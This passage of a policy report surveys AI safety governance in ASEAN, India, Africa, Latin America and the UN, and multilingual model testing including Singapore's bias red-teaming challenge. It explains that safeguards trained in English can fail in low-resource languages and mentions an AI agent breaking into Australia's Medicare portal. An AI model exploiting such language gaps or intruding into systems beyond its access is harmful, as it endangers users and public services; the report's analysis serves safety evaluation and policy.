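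In a speech in Kuala Lumpur, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), said that by August ASEAN was developing the declaration "under Malaysia's leadership". The Sun Malaysia's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reports that he justified the network as support for the Responsible AI Roadmap and as a response to "global calls for an international network to tackle AI safety risks". He was presenting it as both a continuation of local work and ASEAN's part in a global movement.

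Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, chaired a ministerial roundtable at the same event. ERIA, a research institute that serves ASEAN and East Asia, lists ministers or representatives from Brunei, Cambodia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, with Timor-Leste as an observer. Indonesia, the region's largest country, is not on the list, and neither are Laos and Myanmar.

ASEAN's leaders adopted the Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network on 26 October 2025. Its opening lines reaffirm a shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025). The fullest public summary, CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, focuses on the role of civil society. The risks it mentions are misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical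 capacity among members. It does not mention frontier AI, loss of control or alignment. This suggests that they are not prominent in the declaration, but a summary for civil society groups could easily omit a clause on any of them.

The network is voluntary and non-binding, and it respects national sovereignty. Its tasks are to share knowledge, coordinate research, encourage cooperation between disciplines and support the development of national and regional safeguards. CADE mentions no duty on members to report incidents, test systems or open them to inspection. Under the declaration, ministers are to decide how the network will operate and how to fund it sustainably, and Malaysia is to prepare a formal proposal. The declaration also names civil society, universities and industry as partners, so a Malaysian consumer group, for example, could cite it when asking to take part.

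Leaders attached the network to existing bodies, as the theory predicts. It supports the meeting of senior digital officials and the Working Group on AI Governance, whose mandate the ministers had widened in January 2025 to include leading and coordinating ASEAN's AI initiatives. Members therefore don't have to create a new authority, but safety is left with officials who mainly work on the digital economy. These officials can do something about an unreliable chatbot, but a warning about biological weapons would need health and defence ministries, which a network that reports to digital ministers may struggle to reach.

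Talks on digital trade were advancing at the same time. Centre for International Law's *CIL ASEAN News Update* (2025) lists, among the documents from the October summit, a statement that negotiators had substantially concluded the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, ASEAN's planned pact on digital trade. Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030* reports that when ministers next met, in January 2026, they welcomed the safety network and stressed the trade agreement as a driver of growth. CADE's summary also links AI safety to public trust and to ASEAN's competitiveness. The sponsors did present safety as helping the digital economy, so the second prediction holds up well.

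### The secretariat and the months since

At the January meeting in Hanoi, ministers adopted a declaration on the 16th, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration (6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting) including Artificial Intelligence commitments*. They also endorsed the leaders' declaration on the network. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) quotes Gobind calling this "a significant milestone" and reports that the secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur. He described the network as a platform for cooperation in areas such as capacity building.

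The Philippines took over as ASEAN's chair for 2026 and hosted the leaders in Cebu on 8 May, according to the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026). The network therefore has to continue without its sponsor setting ASEAN's agenda. In *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (ASEAN, 2026), a July speech, the secretary-general listed the two guides, the roadmap and the declaration as proof of ASEAN's commitment. The passage closely follows one he used in Kuala Lumpur eleven months earlier, when the declaration was still a draft, so it is better evidence of ASEAN's diplomatic message than of work by the secretariat.

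Partners have begun to treat the network as a point of contact. An ASEAN–Japan text on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications names the working group and the network as channels for cooperation on AI safety. It also proposes exploring closer ties with the Hiroshima AI Process, a Japanese-led effort to set international principles for advanced AI, and calls for models that respect the region's cultures, values and languages. This is a small sign of Acharya's last stage, in which a local version of a foreign idea gains recognition abroad. He also notes that localisation need not change the preferences of the people who first promoted the idea, so Japan's recognition doesn't mean that researchers in London or San Francisco have changed their plans.

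The secretariat's budget, and who funds it, will be a better measure of members' commitment than their speeches. Three people on loan from Malaysia's ministry could run workshops and keep a directory of experts, but they could not evaluate models in ten languages. With a modest common fund, the secretariat could pay universities to write tests in Khmer or Lao and share the results with every member. That would help Cambodia or Laos far more than another set of principles.

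### Who carried the ideas

Many organisations were active around these documents. The table separates those that demonstrably shaped a text or institution from those that were only present.

| Organisation | Strongest evidence of a role | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's digital ministry and MyDIGITAL | Sponsored the network; the secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur | Influence on the network |
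| Singapore's government | Both guides use the headings of its frameworks | Influence on the guides |
| USAID, DAI and Access Partnership | Funded and produced the roadmap | Influence on the roadmap |
| OECD | The expanded guide names it among the bodies whose work ASEAN should align with | Use as a reference |
| AI Safety Asia | Held roundtables while the project was taking shape | Presence |
| Microsoft and the World Economic Forum | Senior staff appeared with Malaysia's minister | Presence |

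AI Safety Asia is unlikely to be the source of the network, though it is the obvious candidate for a hidden influence. Malaysia's project had been endorsed by January 2025, while the roundtables were still under way, and the group's report came out later that year. An official might have picked up the idea at an earlier roundtable, but showing that would require meeting minutes, a draft, or the official's own account.

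In its report, AI Safety Asia urged governments to prepare for frontier AI, but CADE's list of the network's tasks doesn't include such preparation.

Singapore's influence on the guides probably owes a lot to timing and staff. In early 2024, as the US-ASEAN Business Council noted, no ASEAN member had a governance framework specifically for generative AI, but Singapore was writing one. A working group short of specialists will naturally start from an existing draft. This explanation is simpler than norm localisation because it doesn't depend on framing or identity. It also makes it harder to call the result "local", because a framework written for a rich city-state is foreign to Laos in most of the ways that matter.

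Singapore contributed examples to the expanded guide as well as headings. The guide's four case studies include Project Moonshot, a toolkit IMDA developed with industry for testing language models. Elsewhere the guide presents SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages from AI Singapore, the national AI research programme. The guide also includes Thailand's and Vietnam's own language models. Member governments submitted the case studies, so the selection reflects what they wanted to show, and two of the four are about building AI for a national language rather than restraining AI.

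AI Singapore has since taken its discussions to Malaysia. Its *Malaysia's Advancing AI Governance* (2026) reports on a roundtable in Kuala Lumpur where people from government, industry and universities discussed, among other questions, how Malaysia can tackle misuse "while avoiding missed uses of AI". The report appeared in March 2026, after the main decisions on the network, so it isn't evidence of how the network began, though it may matter for what the network does next.

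The OECD's role is harder to judge. The expanded guide recommends that ASEAN keep its guidelines compatible with the work of the OECD and two standards bodies, ISO and NIST, to reduce fragmentation and support cross-border trade. This makes the OECD a standing reference. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* treats trade policy as critical to the spread of AI, which fits ASEAN's economic framing but has little to do with frontier risk.

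*The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*, by Sol Gonzalez, illustrates Malaysia's welcome for the declaration with a photograph of the minister beside a Microsoft vice president and a member of the World Economic Forum's executive committee. The Forum also has a tie to the policy centre involved in the feasibility study. Critics could cite these connections as signs of corporate capture. Testing that claim would require comparing companies' comments on the drafts with the text that leaders adopted, because a photograph can't show what anyone asked for or got.

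### Did Malaysia want safety or leadership?

A simpler, sceptical explanation of the network is that Malaysia wanted regional leadership and investment, and AI safety was a fashionable and inexpensive subject to lead on.

The evidence for Malaysia's leadership is strong, and much of it comes from the country's government. Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem* reproduces a press release saying that the network highlights Malaysia's "leadership in setting a regional agenda on AI". The Sun Malaysia quotes Gobind as saying Malaysia needs a structure that lets it "possess and lead in AI technology". The Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act* describes a national plan to make Malaysia one of the world's leading AI nations by 2030.

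Malaysia was evidently keen to host the network from the start. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) links to a report in The Star from 28 October 2025 about a regional headquarters in Kuala Lumpur by 2026. The report appeared two days after the leaders adopted the declaration and nearly three months before the ministers met to consider how the network would work.

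The case that investment motivated Malaysia is weaker. Malaysia wants data centres, and it classed the network as an economic deliverable. But a voluntary forum for officials offers a company choosing a site very little compared with cheap land and reliable electricity. Officials may believe that a reputation for trustworthy AI attracts investors, as the ministry's talk of balancing innovation with safeguards suggests. Showing that investment drove the decision would take evidence such as a cabinet paper or a statement from an investor.

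Leadership also doesn't fully explain why Malaysia chose safety. The country could have sought a regional office for AI skills or start-ups, which are both roadmap priorities and easier to win support for at home. Safety may have appealed partly because it had become prestigious. The international network of safety institutes had begun only two months before ASEAN endorsed the Malaysian project, and Singapore was its only Southeast Asian member, which left room for another country to lead a regional network. The timing is suggestive, but nobody has shown that Malaysian officials reasoned this way.

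Acharya expects local actors to borrow foreign ideas that increase their own authority, as the kings van Leur described did, so ambition is consistent with his theory of localisation. It does count against the more flattering account, in which a government acted because it studied the risks of advanced AI and found them alarming.

The two motives would lead to different behaviour once safety measures conflict with the host's other interests. A government interested mainly in leadership would pay for conferences and a building, but avoid anything that might upset the companies whose data centres it has tried to attract. A government worried about the risks would let the secretariat publish unflattering test results for those companies' models, or ask data-centre operators to report serious incidents. Malaysia could start by asking its own operators for these reports, without waiting for the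 other members to agree.

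## India, Africa and Latin America: summits, institutes and networks

A month after ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi, India hosted the fourth global AI summit. According to Time, governments originally designed the series to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused mainly on how poorer countries could get and use the technology.

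*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays published by the Carnegie Endowment's Indian centre, puts summit attendance at about 600,000, with delegations from more than 100 countries. It describes a programme with three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups. Six of the groups dealt with skills, inclusion, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and social good, and the seventh was called "Safe and Trusted AI".

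### A declaration without the word "safety"

Singh and colleagues counted how often each summit's declaration refers to AI safety.

| Summit | References to "AI safety" | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

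The number of Delhi endorsements comes from the list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the text. Early reports gave 88 or 89 endorsements, probably because some governments signed late.

Word counts are a crude measure, since a text can deal with safety under another name. The Delhi declaration has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", which recognises "the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. But the words "risk" and "harm" don't appear in the declaration either. It covers neither catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, nor societal ones, such as fraud, disinformation and discrimination. It concentrates on access, so the southern host did not replace catastrophic risk with societal risk.

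The omission of "safety" looks deliberate. According to Singh and colleagues, the working group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of tools for testing AI in the Global South. The declaration recognises a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose. If this is the same project, it was renamed before the final text.

One likely reason is the breadth of the agreement. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel, and the United States and Britain joined after declining to sign in Paris. At the summit the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI, so any text his government could sign would say little about international controls. India also had its own reasons. Singh and colleagues describe a deliberate shift before the summit from frontier risk to practical uses, and India could probably have kept at least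 a sentence on scams if it had wanted one.

Endorsing the declaration commits a government to very little. The declaration mostly "takes note" of voluntary schemes, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without adopting them. One of these schemes, a charter on spreading access to AI, had only 25 endorsers.

Support from the South was also patchy. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are on the ministry's list, and Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana are not among them. The list also omits Argentina and six of ASEAN's eleven members, including Malaysia, whose digital minister spoke in Delhi that week. Some countries may be missing only because a ministry didn't clear the text in time, but the list doesn't support a claim that the declaration represents the Global South.

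One of the schemes it mentions, the Global AI Impact Commons, is a public collection of AI projects that have worked, with details of what each one cost and needed. One entry covers Adalat AI, which Indian courts use and African courts are now piloting. The Commons could also help with safety, although that isn't its main purpose. Singh and colleagues want it to include projects that failed or harmed people. At present, an official in Nairobi can read about how a tool succeeded in India, but would have to look elsewhere to find out whether a similar one had been withdrawn.

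### Frontier risk in a side event

In Delhi, ministers discussed catastrophic risk at a session organised by AI Safety Connect, a group that holds meetings at the AI summits and the UN General Assembly. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises what they said.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, thought the greatest danger was the race towards superintelligence inside the leading laboratories, and he called for a slowdown. He had invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, and he said investors now have little influence over such companies. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, preferred to start with a common system for reporting incidents, which might grow into an international response centre. That idea looks better after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia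 about the break-in at the country's Medicare portal.

The ministers from Southeast Asia were more concerned with what a small state can do. Singapore's Josephine Teo compared AI policy to aviation, where regulators set the distance between aircraft on a runway only after research and simulation. She said a small country can't write the rules for systems that come from elsewhere, but it can invest in testing and help make standards compatible. Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo warned that standards have no practical effect unless an agency can enforce them. He is right, and the problem also applies to the ASEAN network he sponsors, which can't enforce anything.

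Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted poorer countries to join red-teaming exercises with large technology companies, so that these countries learn to build in defences before they deploy a system. This was the session's most practical suggestion for a country like Malawi, if the companies agree to take part.

None of this reached the declaration. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute saying that delegates discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever". Brakel lobbies on these subjects and his institute helped to pay for the side event, so he is not a neutral judge of how urgent those discussions were. The declaration's text does confirm the omission he describes.

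### What the companies promised

The summit's more concrete result was the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

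There are two commitments, and both are voluntary:

- **Usage data.** Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems. India's technology ministry, in a passage that Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes, says the aim is to give governments evidence about AI's effects on employment, skills, productivity and the wider economy.
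- **Multilingual evaluation.** Companies will do more to test their systems in different languages and settings, especially in the Global South. Vaishnaw said in his speech, which Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) transcribes, that the aim is AI that "works effectively" in every country and language.

Vaishnaw gave no deadline for the commitments and named nobody to check that they were met. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) still regard the second commitment as the first of its kind, "clear, albeit nonbinding", and attribute it to years of research and advocacy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for binding rules, told Nolan that "any commitments at all" were a good sign.

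The word "effectively" leaves companies a wide choice of what to test. A developer could test whether its model can answer Khmer-language exam questions about pregnancy. That would count as a multilingual evaluation, and the Cambodian health ministry would like to see the score. But the developer could keep the promise without checking whether the model gives out dangerous information in Khmer that it withholds in English.

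A company could also hide a bad result in an average. If a model handles 98 percent of test questions properly in each of nine languages but only 60 percent in Khmer, its average across all ten is 94.2 percent. The commitment would be much more useful to small language communities if it required a separate score for each language.

### Have they acted?

Three things look like follow-up, but none of them shows that the commitments changed what a company did.

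Anthropic published a brief on how people in India use its Claude chatbot, based on a sample of about one million conversations worldwide. India accounted for 5.8 percent of use, second only to the United States. This is the kind of information that the first commitment describes, but Anthropic was already collecting it before the summit. The conversations date from November 2025, three months earlier, and the brief draws on the fourth report in a series.

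The brief also shows how the usage commitment favours large countries. If the sample matches overall use, it contains roughly 58,000 Indian conversations, enough to break down by occupation. A country with 0.01 percent of use would have about 100, which a company could hardly divide by occupation without making the results meaningless or risking users' privacy. The commitment may therefore be much more useful to India's labour ministry than to those of Laos or Malawi, which might get almost nothing from it.

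In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The brief cites the Delhi commitments and applies them to catastrophic risk, which the Indian government's announcement had not done. It acknowledges that public tests for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities are mostly in English.

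Some of the Forum's advice would close the gaps described above. The Forum tells developers to report results by language instead of as a single score, and to have native speakers write tests from scratch because translated ones can miss local harms. It also recommends measuring "uplift" against what a person could find by searching the web in the same language. If there is little chemistry online in Amharic, for example, a model that explains it in Amharic adds more than the same model does in English.

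The Forum proposes three tiers of coverage: full testing for priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum "safety floor" for low-resource ones. It would choose the priority languages partly by number of speakers and partly by where dangerous groups operate. This is sensible for preventing an attack, but it gives languages such as Lao low priority for every other purpose.

The brief is guidance and contains no new test results or record of which members follow it. The third candidate is weaker still. At another Delhi session, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said she looked forward to "making good on" the commitments. Her example of careful multilingual work was a project Microsoft Research had already carried out with partners in India.

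### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Crampton was speaking at the launch of a new network, held on 20 February from 5 to 6 pm. The AI Safety Connect session on frontier risk ran at the same time, so delegates had to choose between two events about different kinds of safety.

Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) has a transcript. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, introduced the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI and its other founders: the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, which compiles the responsible AI index, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, and the International Innovation Corps. They planned five projects for the first year:

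1. benchmarks for multilingual AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya;
2. a classification of gender-related harms, as the basis for a database of incidents;
3. guidance on public procurement;
4. better methods of evaluation, which ITS Rio will help develop and which the network will apply to AI's effects on jobs;
5. an evaluation of whether AI tools work for doctors and other health staff.

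Aneja argues for the network by saying that many countries in the Global South won't have a safety institute soon, and that charities and researchers close to the users can spot risks a laboratory would miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi. A pregnant woman who says her waters have broken needs to go to a clinic, but the local expression translates literally into English as having thrown away water. A chatbot tested only in English could miss the emergency.

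Other speakers defined "safety" even more broadly. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, gave the example of an advice service for farmers that uses a male-sounding voice, which may make matters worse where women have reason to fear men. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, included environmental damage at every stage from mining to the finished model, which would make a data centre's water use an AI safety problem.

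The broad definition helps the network recruit, but it makes priorities hard to set. Amir Banifatemi, who oversees AI ethics at the consultancy Cognizant, complained at the launch that nobody is clear about what safety means. He thought money was the larger obstacle, because "there is no penalty of not being safe" and so companies don't budget for it.

The procurement project is the one most likely to create such a penalty. If ten governments put the same test into their contracts, a supplier that fails it loses ten sales. Aneja similarly called procurement a lever for shaping markets. But the test has to be cheap enough for a small ministry to run, and most small ministries could not run the Forum's kind of evaluation for biological uplift.

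None of the five projects deals with dangerous capabilities or loss of control, though Thigo's suggestions could include work on either. He asked for regional branches, an annual red-teaming exercise, access to computing power, and a "Global South AI Safety Report". Aneja replied that regional hubs were already planned.

India's government supports the network but puts spreading AI ahead of safety. Abhishek Singh, a leader of the government's IndiaAI Mission, said the "primary objective" was to bring AI to more users, and that this had to be done responsibly. He also suggested that the network could help make companies comply with the Delhi commitments, which would fill the gap left by Vaishnaw's announcement. But the network has no power to demand data. Two of its partners on the benchmark project also worked with Microsoft Research on the earlier one. Their experience is useful, but that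 connection is also a reason to have someone else check Microsoft's results.

### Too many networks

At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran, one of the founders and head of the centre in Madras, listed at least four schemes: the new network, another in Africa for building capacity, a UN effort to link training institutes, and a Chinese one on AI safety "which none of us seem to have heard about". He was involved in two of them. He warned that if each group chases its own "small piece of the pie", funders such as the Gates Foundation will face a series of similar requests.

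Ravindran wants the networks to coordinate and to pick problems that no country can solve alone. Building a Swahili benchmark is a good candidate. Chair pointed out that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak Swahili very differently, and Tanzanians differ again, so a benchmark written in one city would give misleading results elsewhere. Testing whether a model can help a scam gang in one country defraud people in another also needs teams in both countries. Surveying each country's AI laws doesn't require this cooperation, so a network that produces mainly surveys will add little to what its members would have done anyway.

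Duplication has some merit at this stage. Several groups writing tests in Hausa or Hindi would find more faults than one group, and the field is too young for anyone to know which network deserves funding. The main drawback is the burden on the few specialists who have to attend every group's meetings.

### Is Kenya the only southern member?

Thigo said at the launch that he thought Kenya was the only member of the international network of safety institutes from the Global South. This is correct if Singapore, the only other candidate among the ten members, is considered too wealthy to count as part of the Global South.

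Kenya's membership in the network has led to practical work. The Frontier Model Forum lists it among the countries that joined Singapore in testing model safeguards in ten languages. Kenya joined without having an institute of its own, and India is not a member even though it has one.

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. It is a hub that distributes research among universities and other partners, so unlike Britain's institute it has no large laboratory of its own. This suits a country whose expertise is spread over many campuses, but it makes the institute hard for outsiders to notice. Even Ravindran, whose centre does this kind of research, seemed unsure about it when listing the southern countries with institutes, adding "of course India, I presume".

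Because India is not in the network, other governments designed the joint test and agreed what to publish about Telugu, one of the ten languages tested. Telugu is spoken mainly in India, by tens of millions of people. India is not on the list of countries that took part, though Indian specialists may well have helped informally.

### Africa's five-point plan

Segun and colleagues end their paper on African AI safety with a plan that has five parts:

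1. policies that put the rights of the most vulnerable people first;
2. an African AI safety institute;
3. public education about AI;
4. an early-warning system, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages;
5. a yearly forum on AI safety and security under the African Union.

The institute matters most, because it could run the benchmarks and give the forum something to discuss. It did not exist in February 2026, when the Delhi speakers listed the southern countries with institutes. For a continental body, 54 governments would also have to agree on where to base it and who pays, which may take years. Kenya could start sooner with a small national office that tests systems for its neighbours, since it already has the seat in the network.

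The benchmarks have a better foundation. Chair said that Masakhane is building datasets in 50 African languages, twice as many as the plan requires, and would contribute to an African benchmarking project during 2026. Collecting this data recruits speakers and develops methods that a safety test needs, although a training dataset is not itself a safety test. The 50 languages are still a small fraction of the more than 2,000 documented in Africa.

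By a rough calculation, marking the answers would cost more than writing the questions. Suppose the suite has 600 questions in each of 25 languages, or 15,000 in all. If a native speaker can write and check ten an hour, the suite takes 1,500 hours to write, less than one person's working year. At two minutes an answer, marking one model's answers takes 500 hours. If the institute tests four models every three months, marking takes 8,000 hours a year, or between four and five full-time staff, divided among speakers of 25 languages. Crampton made the same point about Microsoft's own evaluations, which have to be repeated because models change after release.

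Using another AI system to grade the answers would cut the cost, but the Frontier Model Forum advises checking the grader separately in each language before relying on it. The savings would therefore be smallest for languages with the fewest speakers available to do that checking.

The yearly forum duplicates a proposal already in the African Union's strategy. Of the five, it is the easiest to arrange and, given Ravindran's warning, to do without. Rights and public education are harder to judge because neither has an endpoint, and a government can claim progress on both by publishing as little as a leaflet.

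Smaller groups are training the people an institute would hire. Abungu's ILINA Program does this and has also produced much of the African writing on catastrophic risk. In Cape Town, AI Safety South Africa offers courses to people who want to enter technical safety research. The University of Cape Town hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which receives money from Canada's IDRC and the British government. IDRC also funded the first responsible AI index and the paper by Segun and colleagues, so one Canadian agency has paid for much of Africa's evidence on AI safety and for one of the centres that will act on it. African governments could change that fairly cheaply, since a hub of this size costs very little compared with a data centre.

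### Latin America legislates

Latin American governments have approached AI mainly through human rights and consumer protection. Ministers from the region adopted the Santiago Declaration in October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, and followed it a year later with the Montevideo Declaration and a plan for regional cooperation. Both declarations are non-binding and focus on ethics, bias and the region's cultures. They draw more on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI than on the work of the AI safety community.

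Brazil has gone further than the declarations with an AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, which its Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the lower house. The bill would ban a few uses, including autonomous weapons and social scoring, and place duties on anyone who supplies or uses high-risk systems. It would also set rules for general-purpose models that could pose systemic risk, and it would require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities.

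Australia found in 2026 that it lacked such a reporting duty. If Brazil's lower house keeps the duty, a foreign company whose agent breaks into a Brazilian ministry would have a legal reason to report it promptly. Brazil has more than 200 million people and could impose fines large enough for a company to notice. Paraguay would struggle to do the same alone, though it might benefit if companies set up one reporting process for the whole region.

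The bill includes these provisions without using the language of alignment. Its structure resembles that of the European Union's AI Act, which took up general-purpose models after ChatGPT drew attention to them. Brazilian legislators may have been persuaded by the risk or may simply have followed the European template. Either way, a binding duty in Brazil would affect companies more than any sentence about frontier risk in the Delhi declaration could have.

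Latin America's safety groups are small and fairly recent. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub developed around the city's public university and introduces students to technical research. ITS Rio works on technology policy more broadly and links Brazil to the Global South Network. No Latin American country belongs to the network of safety institutes, so students who train in Buenos Aires have no government testing body nearby to join.

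### The United Nations

The UN's main attraction is that every country has a seat, whereas only 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to review evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI. Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN's technology office told the launch audience in Delhi that the dialogue would include all 193 member states.

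The UN panel covers AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks. This breadth matters more now that the International AI Safety Report has narrowed its scope. Segun and colleagues include bias and environmental harm in their list of African risks, so the panel is now a more natural source of evidence for them than the report. But covering so much leaves the panel less space for any one danger. The General Assembly also excluded military AI from the panel's remit, and many of the African "loss of control" cases involve military AI.

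Neither body can make rules. The dialogue lets a minister from Malawi speak about systems that her government can't inspect, but nobody has to answer her. She can use it to find allies. If African and Latin American governments make the same request there, such as for incident reports within three days, companies and rich countries will find it harder to ignore than 50 separate speeches.

### Offers from Beijing and Washington

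China promises poorer countries more practical help, including training, shared infrastructure and access to open models. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for developing countries to have an equal voice, and a Chinese-sponsored UN General Assembly resolution in 2024 urged richer states to help them build AI capacity. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably be based in Shanghai.

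These offers have more safety content than the Delhi declaration. The 2023 initiative says that AI should always stay under human control and calls for testing according to a system's level of risk. But the passages are short, and the initiative doesn't say who would do the testing or whether other countries would see the results. An African ministry that adopts a Chinese model would still need its own tests, as it would with an American one.

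The United States makes a rival offer that includes almost nothing on safety. In Delhi, Kratsios told governments that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology, and invited them to build on American systems. Nolan reports that the two powers control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Both have a commercial interest in which equipment poorer countries choose, and both would probably rather discuss access than what happens when a system fails.

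A country courted by both sides can use the competition to ask for conditions. A government choosing between two cloud suppliers could demand results from safety tests in its own languages and a named person to call after an incident, and could reasonably expect at least one supplier to agree. It has to ask before it signs, because a ministry that has stored its records with one company for ten years cannot credibly threaten to leave.

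## Tests of AI systems in regional languages and cultures

A government that asks suppliers for safety test results in its own languages needs to know what the tests can measure. Since late 2024, Singapore has run several such tests with partners across Asia and with other countries' safety institutes.

### Why English safety training may not carry over

After a model has learned to write, developers train it on examples of good and bad replies, including replies to requests it should refuse. If most of those examples are in English, the model has to apply what it learned from them to requests in Khmer. It can do this if it processes a Khmer request much as it processes the same request in English, but that is less likely for a language that is rare in its training data.

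Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Khmer words tend to break into more, smaller pieces than English words, so a safeguard that relies on patterns in English may miss the same request in Khmer.

Other failures occur because nobody taught the model that a particular reply was harmful. A safety team in California may train a model to avoid American racial stereotypes without thinking of stereotypes about Indian castes. Translating the team's training examples into Hindi would not add any about caste.

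Early studies fit this account. *S-Eval* (2024) compared ten models and found that they were less safe in languages with fewer resources. It suggests the reason may be that these languages make up less of the training or alignment data. Three closed models were fairly consistent across languages, so a large gap isn't inevitable. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes XSafety, a benchmark in ten languages, and reports that a change in prompting could cut ChatGPT's unsafe responses to non-English queries by 42 percent. ChatGPT evidently already had some ability to respond safely that it didn't use without the new prompt. Both studies predate today's models, so they are better evidence of the problem's causes than of its current size.

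### Nine countries define a stereotype

Singapore's first challenge was a red-teaming exercise, in which participants deliberately try to make a system fail. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that the regulator organised it with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology met in Singapore. They came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. The participants tested four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's SEA-LION.

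The organisers started from the categories in a benchmark about American social biases and asked the experts which mattered most in their own countries. India's participants added caste, and South Korea's added physical appearance. Vietnam's participants chose age, particularly bias against young people, because Vietnamese people tend to regard their elders as wiser.

Participants wrote to the models as ordinary users would. In one response they flagged, a model wrote a conversation between three prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A Singaporean would recognise three local stereotypes, but a grader in London might see only a diverse group of characters.

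Local knowledge doesn't always settle whether a model's answer is appropriate. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar, and a participant flagged the answer as not regionally inclusive. IMDA thought the complaint might be unwarranted, since many Indians look for a partner from their own region.

### Seventy percent of what?

The challenge's two best-known figures are that 86.1 percent of bias incidents took only one prompt and that 69.4 percent were in regional languages. Campaign Asia reported both in *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*, and both appear in IMDA's report. They are percentages of the 1,335 responses from the in-person event that graders accepted as biased.

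The scoring contributed a lot to the 86.1 percent figure. Participants earned three points for succeeding with one prompt, two points for two prompts and one point for three, because IMDA wanted short exchanges that it could later turn into a benchmark. The figure shows that a single prompt can be enough to produce a biased reply, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. The share could still have been 86.1 percent if participants had tried 20 prompts for every success.

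The 69.4 percent is the share of incidents that were in regional languages, not a failure rate. Failure rates also depend on how many attempts people made in each language.

| Attempts in regional languages | Attempts in English | Failure rate, regional | Failure rate, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 3,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 14% | 6% |

In the first row, the models are equally safe in English and regional languages, and people tried regional languages more often. In the second, the models fail more than twice as often in regional languages. IMDA's report supports neither conclusion because it does not give the number of attempts.

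Participants flagged 1,380 responses as biased in regional languages and 829 in English, so regional languages supplied 62.5 percent of the flagged responses. Graders accepted 927 of the regional-language responses (67.2 percent) and 408 of the English ones (49.2 percent), which brought the regional-language share of accepted incidents to 69.4 percent. Had graders accepted the same proportion in both groups, that share would still have been 62.5 percent. It is therefore high mostly because participants flagged more responses in regional languages.

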